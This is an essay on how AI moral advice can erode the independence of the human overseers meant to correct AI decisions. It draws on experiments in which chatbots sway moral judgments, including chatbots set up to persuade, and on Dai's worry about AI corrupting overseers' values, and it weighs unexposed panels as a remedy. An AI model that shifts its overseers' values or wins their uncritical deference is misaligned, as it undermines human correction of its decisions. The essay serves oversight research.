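# Keeping human moral judgment independent of AI advice

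## Why correcting an AI needs judgment it did not shape

Human oversight of AI means giving people the authority to approve, reject or correct what an AI system decides. When the decisions are moral, such as which patient gets the last bed or which risks a city may impose on its residents, oversight only makes sense if the people in charge have moral views of their own on which to base corrections. But people also use AI systems to form those views, sometimes the same system whose decisions they review. Keeping some human moral judgment independent of AI advice is a problem in AI safety, and work on it draws on the psychology of advice and the statistics of combining opinions.

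In a hypothetical hospital, an AI system ranks patients for intensive care and a nine-member ethics board reviews the rankings. In the first month, the board objects to about three rankings in ten. The members find the same AI helpful on their own laptops, where it summarises the file, sets out considerations on each side and, if asked, offers a view on who should go first. Six months later, the board objects to almost none of the rankings. The system may have improved, or the members may have adopted its approach to triage, but the minutes would record agreement in either case.

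The board is an *overseer*, a person or body entitled to approve, reject or correct an AI's judgments. Its members have had *exposure*, which is contact with AI moral advice, either directly by asking a model or indirectly through colleagues, newspapers or guidelines that a model has shaped. The hospital may have lost an *independent moral signal*, which consists of human moral judgments whose content the AI under review did not cause. Independence depends on what caused a judgment, whether or not it agrees with the AI's. A member who works through a file alone and arrives at the AI's ranking therefore still supplies an independent signal, but an objection that came out of a chat with the same model is not independent.

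*The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) warns that having a human in the loop guarantees little control if that person's role shrinks to quickly approving what the machine proposes. The hospital's problem is harder to spot because its board may be slow, careful and sincere.

Four proposals aim to preserve some independent source of judgment. An institution can keep a group of people away from AI advice and compare their judgments with the AI's (an *unexposed panel*). It can have overseers record their judgment before they see the AI's recommendation, with no changes allowed afterward (a *precommitted judgment*). Overseers can take advice from models built by different developers, in the hope that the models err on different cases. Or the institution can appoint people to find the strongest case against the AI's verdict (*adversarial review*).

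The worry behind these proposals predates ChatGPT. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* and the discussion beneath it, Wei Dai (2019) wrote of "AI-mediated value corruption", which could be intentional or unintentional. Dai challenged the hope that a *corrigible* AI, one that lets its overseers correct it, would be safe enough. Such an AI would have to ask its overseers about many things it was unsure of, and Dai did not see what it should do if the questions could corrupt them. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah was more hopeful. He thought overseers who cared about the matter would think about drift in their own values and tell the AI to be careful, and the AI could hold back risky questions until somebody, perhaps with its help, had a theory of which questions corrupt. Dai doubted that caution would be enough, since people can want to be careful without knowing how, and thought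 that corruption which set in before a remedy existed would probably stay.

Much of that disagreement is about whether anyone, human or machine, can tell a good moral argument from one that merely persuades. A contributor to the thread *How to prevent “aligned” AIs from unintentionally corrupting human values?* argued that the longer people and AIs live together, the harder it becomes to work out what people would have valued without AIs. The same contributor pointed out that a change that is corruption under one ethical system can be an improvement under another. An independent moral signal, collected while that is still possible, gives a little evidence of what people would value without AI influence.

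### How far AI advice moves moral judgment

In 2019 this was conjecture, but experiments followed within weeks of ChatGPT's release. In December 2022, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023, *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*) asked the chatbot whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and it argued sometimes for and sometimes against. A week later they showed these answers to people who then judged one of two trolley dilemmas. Some judged whether to switch a runaway trolley onto a track where it kills one person instead of five, and others whether to push a large stranger off a bridge to stop it. Half of the participants read that ChatGPT had written the advice, and the rest read that it came from a moral adviser.

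Most people reject pushing the stranger, but advice in favour reversed that majority. When participants thought the advice came from a moral adviser, 72% approved of pushing after advice in favour and 17% after advice against. When ChatGPT was named as the source, the figures were 63% and 25%. The team analysed only the 767 of 1,851 recruits who could afterwards identify both the adviser and the advice. That filter suits the researchers' question, but people who noticed and remembered the advice were probably moved most by it, so the effect on an ordinary reader may be smaller.

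At the end of the questionnaire, 80% of participants said they would have judged the same way without the advice. Yet the judgments they believed they would have made still leaned towards whichever advice they had received. This result is more troubling for oversight because it means an institution cannot correct for an AI's influence simply by asking its overseers how much the AI has influenced them.

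A follow-up experiment tested whether a chatbot persuades because it can argue. In *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025), 1,269 people judged the bridge dilemma in May 2023, and some of them saw ChatGPT's recommendation without its argument. With the argument, 70% approved of pushing when ChatGPT favoured it and 27% when it did not. Without the argument, the figures were 77% and 23%, so the effect was no weaker. The final version, *Justification optional*, suggests that people find moral dilemmas a burden and that advice from anyone, not just a chatbot, is an easy way out. The results are dated in one respect, because by the time of the write-up ChatGPT recognised the trolley problem and no longer took sides on it.

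*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with a total of 1,925 participants. In these studies, ChatGPT's advice worked much like an expert's, but some decisions were resistant to it, particularly those rooted in negative emotions.

Trolley problems are also an odd way to study everyday influence, and people can change their minds in different ways. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) addressed both points in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. They distinguish deferring to an adviser from being convinced by the adviser's reasons, though the two can mix. People defer when they believe something because a particular source endorsed it, as most people believe a physicist about exotic states of matter without checking. They are convinced by reasons when they weigh what the adviser says and see the point for themselves,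 which can happen even if the adviser is untrustworthy.

In their first study, 189 people in the UK considered six ordinary dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell an uncle an old laptop for $200, then finds an online buyer who will pay $300. GPT-4o had written four-sentence advice for the selfish option and for the altruistic one. Participants were told that the advice came either from ChatGPT or from "Frederick Shields", who had a philosophy PhD, and then marked their view on a 100-point slider. Selfish advice moved answers about 13 points towards the selfish option compared with altruistic advice. The stated source made no detectable difference to the answers, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT.

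In the second study, 490 people answered a dilemma, used a chatbot called AdviceAI, and then answered the dilemma again after seeing AdviceAI's recommendation. For half of them, the researchers had told the chatbot to be useful. For the others, it gave nonsensical advice, such as suggesting daily interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plant to a participant who complained of idle teammates. Participants noticed the difference and rated the two versions about 70 points apart, but they followed both. Among people who had seen the useful version, answers differed by about 24 points depending on whether the advice was selfish or altruistic. The gap was no smaller among those who had seen the nonsensical version, so if people were deferring to AdviceAI, it was not because of its track record.

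The third study, with 663 people, varied the reasons AdviceAI gave for its recommendation, which was always the selfish option. Some participants got plausible reasons, some got absurd ones, such as the claim that laptops become sentient and resent a low price, and some got a neutral retelling of the dilemma instead of reasons. Plausible reasons shifted answers no more than no reasons did, although participants who got them reported more rethinking. In those two groups together, the average answer fell from 25 to 17 on a scale from −50 (selfish) to 50 (altruistic). Absurd reasons moved answers about 7 points toward the altruistic end, which the researchers had not predicted.

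Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and follow it if nothing looks wrong. That is reasonable, but a bare recommendation followed by a retelling of the problem may instead prompt readers to think up their own reasons, and the study's design cannot distinguish that from deference. The study had enough participants to detect a modest advantage for advice that came with reasons, but it could have missed a slight one. The reasons participants saw also supported making an extra hundred dollars at an uncle's expense, and a really good moral argument might have had more effect.

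In an experiment in Russia, an AI influenced people's moral judgments more when it gave reasons. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) adapted the psychologist Solomon Asch's classic experiment, in which a participant hears a group of actors give the same wrong answer. The 165 participants judged 18 trolley-style dilemmas alone, on a video call where four of six actors answered first, or after a supposed AI had answered, with or without a sentence or two of justification. On most dilemmas, the actors and the AI gave answers that went against the prevailing moral view. The AI that gave reasons moved people about as far as the human majority did, and the AI without reasons moved them significantly less.

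This may fit with the British results better than it first appears. A bare answer that offends common morality looks like a malfunction, and interviewed participants in that group did call the machine under-trained. Adding a short appeal to principle could remove that warning sign without persuading anyone. This is a guess, and the studies differ in too many other ways (language, a robotic voice, the kind of dilemma) to settle it.

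Venerina and colleagues also had participants write their answers down after speaking. In the group facing a human majority, 56% of spoken answers differed from the written ones, as people conformed aloud but kept their own view on paper. The share was 2.6% with the reasoning AI and 0.8% with the bare AI. Part of this contrast arises because contradicting a machine carries no social penalty, so people have little to hide. The contrast still matters for how a board should vote. A secret ballot recovers members' private views when colleagues have pressed them, but if an AI has changed those views, the ballot will record the changed ones.

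Chatbots set up to persuade can shift people's moral judgments without drawing attention. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people discuss moral scenarios with one chatbot that nudged their ratings up or down and another that kept to neutral talk. Ratings moved in the intended direction only after conversations with the first chatbot, though participants found both equally convincing. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, gave 124 people a chatbot that argued either from rules or from consequences across 20 dilemmas, and each group shifted towards its chatbot's ethics. An ordinary assistant has no such instructions, but any moral slant it has reaches all its users.

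### What an overseer's agreement is worth

We can partly calculate how much this damages oversight. As an invented example, suppose an overseer without exposure agrees with the AI 80% of the time when the AI is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, the overseer's agreement multiplies the odds that the AI is right by the probability of agreement if the AI is right, divided by the probability of agreement if it is wrong. That is 0.8/0.3, or 2.67. Similarly, disagreement multiplies the odds that the AI is wrong by 0.7/0.2, or 3.5.

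Now let the overseer follow the AI in some share of cases whatever they would have thought alone. Call this share the *deferral rate*, ε. In the remaining cases the overseer judges as before. Agreement then multiplies the odds that the AI is right by

(ε + 0.8(1 − ε)) / (ε + 0.3(1 − ε)).

The last column of the table assumes an AI that is right in four cases out of five.

| Deferral rate ε | Factor for agreement | Wrong verdicts the overseer objects to | Chance the AI is right, given agreement |
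|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.67 | 70% | 91% |
| 0.25 | 1.79 | 53% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 1.38 | 35% | 85% |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 7% | 81% |

At a deferral rate of 0.9, agreement raises confidence in the AI only from 80% to 81%. A hospital that believes its board is independent will put the figure at 91%. The board's members cannot correct that estimate if they are like the four in five of Krügel and colleagues' participants who thought they would have reached the same view unaided. ε can also change, since reliance can grow with use.

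Unlike agreement, disagreement keeps its full value as evidence when the overseer defers, though it becomes rarer. The overseer objects to 0.7(1 − ε) of the wrong verdicts and 0.2(1 − ε) of the right ones, so the (1 − ε) cancels and an objection is still 3.5 times as likely when the verdict is wrong. Suppose 200 of 1,000 rankings are wrong, and treat the board as a single overseer. Without deferral it objects to 300 of them, 140 wrong and 160 right. At ε = 0.9 it objects to only 30, of which 14 are wrong, and the other 186 mistaken rankings go through. That 3% objection rate exactly matches the hospital's six-month record. Better rankings alone could not explain it, because a board with these habits would object to 20% of rankings even if every one were right. But the hospital could draw that conclusion only if it knew how often its board objects to correct rankings, and in ethics it has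 no independent way to establish which rankings are correct.

No experiment has measured ε for working overseers. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) gives a rough idea from the laboratory. After reading a counterargument from a language model, 32% of participants reversed their judgment of the switch dilemma and 37% reversed theirs of the bridge dilemma, though some may have been wavering anyway. If an overseer dropped a third of their would-be objections in this way, their agreement would multiply the odds that the AI is right by about 1.6, and they would object to fewer than half of its mistakes.

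Using a single ε is a simplification. Landes and colleagues found that deference breaks down when the advice is visibly absurd, so ε is probably low for absurd verdicts and higher for plausible ones. Such overseers still catch obvious errors, but they miss the plausible ones that a hospital sets up an ethics board to find.

Persuading an overseer with reasons can destroy as much evidence as blind deference does. The overseer may still benefit from being persuaded. The guidelines for classifying conversations in *Who's in Charge?* (2026) count it as genuine moral learning, not a distortion of values, when a user reflects on an AI's perspective and comes to hold the new view as authentically their own. But the hospital needs the overseer's judgment as evidence of whether the AI's verdict is right. If the AI's arguments win over the same fraction of would-be objectors whether its verdict is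 right or wrong, that fraction can replace ε in the formula, and the evidence is lost at the same rate as under blind deference. The ChatGPT of December 2022 came close to that condition, since it swayed people both for and against pushing the stranger.

Arguments do less harm if they are more persuasive for right verdicts than for wrong ones. But the overseer's agreement becomes better evidence than it was before exposure only if the arguments win over objectors to right verdicts at more than nine times the rate for objectors to wrong ones. The threshold is this high because an independent overseer objects to 70% of wrong verdicts but only 20% of right ones, which leaves many more objections to lose when the AI is wrong. Suppose the arguments win over half of the objectors when the AI is right and a tenth when it is wrong. The factor for agreement falls from 2.67 to 2.43, while the factor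 for disagreement rises from 3.5 to 6.3, because an objection that survives a good argument deserves more attention. The overseer's own judgments also become more accurate, rising from 78% to about 85% if the AI is right four times in five. There is therefore a case for letting overseers consult the AI, and *The social consequences of AI delegation* is right that such advice can improve poor decisions. But the case depends on people being much better at resisting bad moral arguments than good ones, and there is little experimental evidence of that so far.

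### How many judges a board contains

The hospital has nine members on its board, and nine opinions ought to be better than one. How much better depends on how far the members' errors go together. Let each judge's rating of a case miss the right answer by an error with variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two judges. The average of n ratings then has an error variance of

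σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

For m judges with unrelated errors it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number* of independent judges:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.2, nine judges are equivalent to about three and a half independent ones, a hundred to 4.8, and a thousand to 4.98. The effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, or five in this case, however many judges join. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out this kind of equivalence for experts who supply numerical estimates. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* concludes that consulting many experts is often not worthwhile, because each extra one adds almost nothing. It also notes that agreement among experts varies a great deal between fields.

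*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined ten AI models judging other models' answers, a mostly non-moral task, and found an average error correlation of 0.206. By the formula, which discounts for correlated errors, the ten count as 3.51 independent judges, and as no more than that when they all agree.

A shared adviser raises ρ. Imagine that the hospital's board has nine members like the overseer described earlier, who agrees with the AI in 80% of the cases it gets right and 30% of those it gets wrong, and that their errors are linked only through the cases the AI gets wrong. If the AI is right 80% of the time and no member defers to it, the correlation between two members' errors is about 0.01, and the board is equivalent to 8.4 independent judges. If every member defers half the time, the correlation rises to 0.29 and the board is equivalent to 2.7 independent judges. If every member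 defers 90% of the time, it is equivalent to 1.2. Between no deferral and 90% deferral, each member's own error rate falls slightly, from 22% to 20%, so assessing the members one at a time would show an improvement.

Majority voting makes this worse when ε is high enough. When the AI's verdict is wrong, the probability that each member sides with it is ε + 0.3(1 − ε), which exceeds one half once ε passes 2/7, or about 29%. A larger board catches more of the AI's mistakes if ε is below that threshold, but approves more of them if ε is above it. The percentages are invented, and changing them would move the threshold, but one exists whenever an unaided overseer would reject most wrong verdicts.

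Suppose the hospital takes the AI off the members' laptops and has them vote by sealed ballot. It now has *procedural independence*, because the judges see neither each other's answers nor the AI's. But the formula requires *independence of error*, meaning that the judges do not tend to be wrong on the same cases, and procedural independence does not guarantee that. Nine doctors who trained at the same school, work under the same guidelines and read the same case summary can all overlook the same patient's interests without talking to each other. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gives a clear example from outside ethics, in which nine AI judges did a labelling task with known answers. If their errors had been unrelated, all nine should have been wrong together on fewer than one item in a thousand, but they were wrong together on 51, and their effective number was 2.18.

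The errors that matter most for oversight are the ones people share with the AI. Even an overseer who has never used a chatbot can share them, since language models learned from human writing and will have picked up human blind spots. The 30% in the running example measures this overlap before any exposure to AI. If the overlap were 60% and the overseer never deferred, their agreement would be worth a factor of 1.33, slightly less than that of an overseer who shares 30% of the AI's errors and defers half the time. At 80%, the overseer's agreement would be no evidence that the AI is right, even with perfect procedural independence.

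## Panels of people kept away from AI advice

A panel that never sees AI advice has a deferral rate of zero, even if everyone else's rises. It doesn't correct the errors that people and models share. But it would measure something the hospital didn't know: how often people without AI advice object to the system's current rankings. If the panel objects to three in ten of this month's rankings, the same rate at which the board objected at first, then better rankings probably don't explain why the board stopped objecting.

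### How a panel would run

The hospital should first draw the panel's cases at random from everything the AI has ranked, including rankings the board passed without discussion. If the board picked the cases itself, it would choose the ones that already bothered it, and mistakes that looked plausible would never reach the panel.

Sending letters to a random sample of local residents is a better way to recruit a panel than advertising on a crowd-work site, where people do small online tasks for a fee. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Leib Litman found social networks whose members trade tips on getting into paid surveys, and Facebook posts offering worker accounts for sale. If word gets out that a panel pays people who don't use AI, people like these will claim not to use it. So the screening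 questionnaire should hide its purpose by including questions about newspapers and phones, and it should ask what people did in the past month instead of whether they "use AI".

Many people would answer that last question wrongly in good faith. In a February survey of US adults by Pew Research Center (2026), 63% of men and 57% of women said they read the AI summaries that appear above search results, but only 50% of men and 47% of women said they ever used a chatbot. So among people who never use chatbots, at least a quarter of the men and about a fifth of the women read AI summaries. A summary that answers "should I tell my brother about the will" might affect someone's ethics, though one that gives a shop's opening hours will not.

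The rules have to specify which AI tools panel members must avoid. A ban on all AI tools would cover spam filters and satnavs, which give no moral advice. A ban on asking AI moral questions would be easier to follow, but people do not always notice that a question is moral. For example, someone who asks a chatbot how to word a message to their sister about their father's care also gets a view of what family members owe each other. A workable rule probably bans chatbots, search summaries and tools that draft text, and allows other AI tools.

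Members also need the facts of each case, but the hospital could easily bias them by giving them the AI-written case summaries that its board reads. The order of facts in a summary can favor one verdict, for example if it opens with a patient's drinking and closes with her two children. People should write the panel's briefings from the original records, without a model drafting or shortening them, and someone who has not seen the AI's ranking should check them for slant. Each member reads the briefing, judges alone, and hands in a verdict with a sentence of reasons before any discussion.

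A second group, whose members use AI as they normally do, judges the same cases from the same briefings. The hospital matches this group to the panel on age, education, income and whatever else it can measure. A gap between the two groups' judgments suggests that AI is changing people's views. A gap between the panel's judgments and the system's rankings shows where unadvised people disagree with the system, though whether the panel should then prevail is a separate question. The hospital must also decide whether the second group may consult AI during the session. If it may, the gap between the groups will include the effect of advice about those cases, rather than only differences that existed before the session.

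### Degrees of isolation

"Kept away from AI" can mean that people have never used it, have stopped using it for some months, or have no access to it while making their judgments.

People who have never used AI are the best evidence of what others would value without it, although AI still influences them indirectly and their number is shrinking. People who have stopped using AI are easier to find, and comparing them with people who kept using it can show whether current use is changing people's views. However, those who stopped still carry any influence AI had on them before.

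Keeping people away from AI advice only while they judge is easy, and it blocks the kind of influence that Krügel and Landes and their colleagues measured in their experiments. It cannot remove a way of thinking that someone absorbed over a year of daily AI use. Researchers already use small groups of this kind as controls. Venerina and colleagues used the answers of people who judged alone as a baseline for the other groups. They also used them to learn what people typically thought about each dilemma, so that the scripted answers could contradict it. Any hospital could set up such a group in an afternoon. A standing panel, which an institution would keep for years and consult about each new model, is much harder to recruit and to keep away from AI advice.

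### Who does not use AI

About half of US adults might qualify as never having used a chatbot. *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) puts the figure at 51%, based on the same Pew survey of 5,119 people. Of that group, 67% said they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next twelve months, and 5% said they were very or extremely likely to.

Other counts differ widely. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 65% of US adults in May 2026 had used a language model in the past week. The rise from 49% who had ever used a chatbot in February is hard to explain by growth alone, because few of the non-users expected to start. The surveys must differ in whom they reached or how people understood the question. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates from data that devices send back that only 31% of working-age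 Americans use AI. A recruiter who relied on one of these numbers could be badly wrong about how many candidates there are.

Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) reports that 33% of people in the European Union in 2025 had used generative AI in the previous three months. The European figures below use that measure, while the American figures count people who have ever used a chatbot.

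| Group | Share who use AI |
|---|---|
| US, under 30 | 66% |
| US, 30 to 49 | 61% |
| US, 50 to 64 | 42% |
| US, 65 and over | 23% |
| EU, 16 to 24 | 64% |
| EU, 65 to 74 | 7% |
| EU, high level of education | 49% |
| EU, medium level | 26% |
| EU, low level | 22% |
| Denmark | 48% |
| Romania | 18% |

AI use also varies with education in the United States. *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (USAFacts, 2026) draws on Census Bureau data from June 2025, in which 30% of people who had not finished high school reported AI use in their household, compared with 56% of people with some college. The differences between countries are larger. Microsoft estimates that 70% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates use AI, compared with 18% worldwide. An Emirati hospital could find many non-users abroad, but their moral views would reflect those of another country.

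These differences make a simple comparison between the panel and AI users misleading. Pew's age figures, applied to the US adult population, imply that roughly six in ten never-users are 50 or older, compared with about three in ten users. An invented example shows the effect. If 60% of people under 50 and 40% of older people would give the last bed to the younger of two patients, and AI had changed nobody's mind, about 54% of users and about 48% of the panel would favour the younger patient. Age alone would account for the six-point gap.

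Matching on age would remove that gap but not unmeasured differences, and the reasons people give for avoiding chatbots suggest that such differences exist. Among the never-users in Gottfried and colleagues' survey, 83% gave lack of interest as a reason, 79% worried about their personal information and 76% did not trust chatbots to be accurate. Someone who doubts a chatbot's accuracy may also dislike the idea of a machine ranking patients, and may object to its rankings more often for that reason alone.

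Measuring both groups before the AI is introduced helps somewhat. If the panel and the users differed by six points when the hospital installed the system and by fifteen a year later, only the nine-point increase needs explaining. Subtracting the earlier difference assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the AI. The result is also less precise than a single comparison, because all four measurements have sampling error. If each measurement uses new people, every group has to be twice as large to give the same precision.

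Random assignment is better. The hospital could recruit only AI users and randomly choose half of them to give up AI for three months. The two halves would then start with the same mix of ages and moral views, apart from chance differences, so the abstainers' moral outlook could not be what made them abstain. But both halves would have used AI before the trial. If they still agree after three months, AI may have had no influence on them, or its influence may have outlasted the trial.

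Dropouts can also reintroduce the bias, since the abstainers who give up will tend to be the ones who relied on AI most. The usual remedy is to analyse everyone as part of the group they were randomly assigned to, even if they broke its rules. This keeps the comparison fair but shrinks the measured difference between the groups.

An institution that could afford both kinds of panel would run both, because their weaknesses differ. Selection cannot explain a gap between people randomly assigned to use AI and people randomly assigned to abstain, and the abstainers' past exposure to AI would tend to shrink that gap, not create it. So if never-users and assigned abstainers both differ from users in the same direction, AI influence is a much better explanation than it would be if the only evidence came from never-users.

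### Who would cheat

All of this assumes that people who agree to avoid AI actually avoid it. The best evidence comes from research on paid survey-takers and crowd workers, but hardly any of it concerns moral questions, and most of the participants had not promised to avoid AI.

Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used a language model for a summarising task. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, point out that answering a survey is a different task. In July and August 2025 they gave 250 people a short survey about drones and privacy, and recorded what they copied, pasted and typed. They flagged people for possible AI use if they copied question text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted at least once for every open question, or admitted using AI. They flagged 8% of people who took the basic version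 on Prolific, a platform popular with academics, and 84% on Mechanical Turk.

Nobody on Prolific admitted to using AI, even though participants were told that their answer would not affect their pay. Either a few people lied or the test misjudged them. The test also misses anyone who asks a chatbot on their phone and then ticks a box, which matters more for a moral panel than for a survey with long written answers.

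Asking people not to use AI may help. Xu and Malkin suspected AI use by none of the 50 Prolific users who got such a request and four of the 50 who did not, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected use, but it was still at least 27.5%, and 29% of respondents now gave worthless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policies.

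Respondents whom Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI also gave different opinions from other respondents on six of nine multiple-choice questions. For instance, they were more comfortable with drones capturing their image in private spaces such as bedrooms. The researchers could not tell whether a model had supplied these opinions or the respondents had clicked at random, and either would be bad for a panel.

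Secret AI use does more damage when it shapes an answer than when it only changes the wording. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a review that makes this distinction, puts reported use at close to a third in crowd work that involves a lot of writing. A panel member who has a model fix their grammar breaks the rule but does little harm. If they ask the model what to think, their answer no longer shows their own judgment, though it may be just as polished. Researchers are not good at detecting either kind of use. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers reported seeing AI-generated ones. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that newer researchers may be missing some.

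A newer worry is that AI agents complete surveys with no human involved. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent that did this and passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials. Whether such agents are common is disputed. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a later study that flagged fewer than 1% of some 4,800 responses from twelve companies as probably not human, and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Prolific paid for that study and supplied the detection tool. Westwood declined to work on the study and objects that outsiders cannot check its claims because Prolific has not released the tool to them.

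The low figure and Xu and Malkin's high ones can both be right. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), some of whom have ties to Prolific, argue in *Reply to Westwood* that the literature confuses agents that complete surveys with people who get help from a model. Of the two, a panel that meets in person has to worry only about people who get help, and the evidence about them is less reassuring.

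If a panel must avoid AI only while it judges, supervising the room and collecting phones will mostly prevent its use. No comparable safeguard exists for panelists who promise to avoid AI at home for months. Survey companies can check that a member is a real person, and Verasight's *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025) describes how one company does so with phone numbers, public records and location. These checks don't detect whether that person has been using a chatbot at home.

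The hospital can at least estimate how many members cheat without finding out which ones. In a technique called randomised response, each member tosses a coin in private, says "yes" if it lands heads, and otherwise answers truthfully whether they have used AI. A "yes" therefore doesn't prove that a member has cheated. If a share c of members have cheated, the expected share of yeses is 0.5 + 0.5c, so 65% yeses would suggest c = 0.3. With 385 members, the margin of error on c is about ten percentage points either way.

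### How many people, and at what price

Suppose the hospital wants to compare the share of panel members who approve a ranking, p₁, with the share of AI users who do, p₂. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of people it needs in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Distinguishing 50% from 60% takes a sample of about 385. Distinguishing 50% from 55% takes about 1,560, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the sample needed. A collapse as large as the one on the hospital's board would show up in a few dozen rankings, so the larger samples are for catching a shift early.

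If a share c of the panel secretly uses AI, and those members' views have moved as far as those of open users, the measured gap between the panel and open users shrinks to 1 − c times its true size. Detecting the gap then requires a sample 1/(1 − c)² times as large.

| Secretly exposed share of the panel | What is left of a 10-point gap | People per group, 10-point gap | People per group, 5-point gap |
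|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 points | 385 | 1,560 |
| 8% (Xu and Malkin's Prolific figure) | 9.2 points | 455 | 1,840 |
| 30% | 7 points | 786 | 3,180 |
| 84% (their Mechanical Turk figure) | 1.6 points | 14,500 | 58,700 |

Cheating at the Prolific rate is a minor problem, at 30% it doubles the panel size needed, and at the Mechanical Turk rate it makes the panel pointless. If the hospital knows the cheating rate c, it can estimate the true gap by dividing the observed gap by 1 − c, but this increases the sampling error by the same factor, so the hospital still needs just as many recruits.

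These numbers are for a single case. A panel that judges forty cases should expect about two false alarms even if AI has influenced nobody. Detecting a ten-point gap while keeping the chance of any false alarm at 5% takes about 810 people per group.

A panel of 385 people can show, to within a few percentage points, what people unexposed to AI advice think. It provides less evidence about what is right than 385 independent judges would, because the panel members' errors are correlated, which limits how much accuracy more people can add.

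The cost depends mostly on how much the institution asks of people. Xu and Malkin paid respondents $15 an hour. At that rate, half an hour from each of 770 people (385 in each group) costs about $5,800, before platform fees and briefing writers' wages. Detecting the five-point gap would cost about $23,400. Paying people to abstain can cost much more, since a hypothetical $50 a month for 385 people over six months would add $115,500.

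Proper deliberation costs far more. Climate Assembly UK, which brought together 108 members of the public in 2020 to hear experts and make recommendations, had a budget of about £520,000, or £4,800 a member. At that rate, a panel of 385 would cost about £1.9 million. A hospital could hardly justify that for its own use, but a government or a large AI developer could.

### The sequestered jury

The closest precedent for isolating people to keep their judgment independent is jury sequestration. A judge who fears that publicity will sway jurors can have them live in a hotel under guard, with limits on news and phone calls, until the trial is over.

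Sequestering a jury for a short trial is affordable. Florida officials put the cost for George Zimmerman's 2013 murder trial at about $33,000 for roughly three weeks, or $1,500 a day for six jurors and a few alternates. Long isolation is harder to sustain. The jurors in O. J. Simpson's 1995 trial spent almost nine months in a Los Angeles hotel. The judge dismissed ten of them, and thirteen once refused to come to court after he removed some of the deputies who guarded them. The final jury reached a verdict in under four hours. Critics blamed exhaustion, but twelve people who agreed would also have decided quickly.

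Panel members would not need guards, and giving up chatbots is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up one's family, but a panel could still lose many members. The Simpson trial lost ten of its 24 jurors and alternates (42%) to dismissal, and people who last nine months may not resemble those who leave. Sequestration also can't undo influences from before it begins. Courts question jurors before the trial about what they already believe, and the hospital would have to do the same with its screening questions.

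### Panels of simulated people

Having a language model simulate the panel would be much cheaper. The hospital could tell it to answer as a 70-year-old retired bus driver who has never used AI, and then as 384 other people. There is some support for this idea. Dillion and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios had a correlation of 0.95 with people's ratings.

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, suspected that the model was reacting to familiar wording. They changed a few words, sometimes a single letter, in each of 30 of the scenarios, greatly changing the meaning. 374 people and four models rated either version from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). When a man cut off an elder's beard "to shame him", people rated it −2.9 and GPT-4o-mini rated it −3.9. When he did it "to shave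 him", people rated it 0.5 and the model rated it −3.8. The model also gave about 3.8 to both a campaign to free wrongfully convicted prisoners, which people liked, and one to free rightfully convicted prisoners, which people disliked.

The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original scenarios, but at about 0.5 to 0.6 on the reworded ones. CENTAUR, one of the four models, did no better than the model it was built from, despite extra training on about ten million human responses from psychology experiments.

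The first set of correlations may have overstated the agreement between models and people anyway. People rated every original scenario clearly good or clearly bad, with no average rating between −1.9 and 2.4, so a model could score very well just by separating the good from the bad. The reworded scenarios have ratings closer to the middle, and some are absurd (in one, somebody closes a lift door on an elderly mosquito), so high agreement is harder to reach. But a hospital would want a panel precisely for cases near the middle.

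All four models are old by now, and a current one may well distinguish shaming from shaving, but its guess at what the bus driver would think is still not a human judgment, so it cannot be an independent moral signal. If the hospital asks the same system that ranks its patients, that system is also evaluating its own rankings. The guess could be accurate, but the only way to find out is to ask real people who have stayed away from AI. Schröder and colleagues cite a similar argument about psychology, that anyone who must check a simulation against human data could have used the human data instead.

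### Whether it is fair to ask

Giving up AI for months would be a burden on panel members. About four in ten employed Americans under 50 use chatbots at work, according to Pew Research Center, and some of them would work more slowly without one or have to explain themselves to a manager. People also ask chatbots about their health, and it would be hard to defend making panel members go without medical information for the sake of a research design. The ban therefore needs exceptions, and members should report when they use them.

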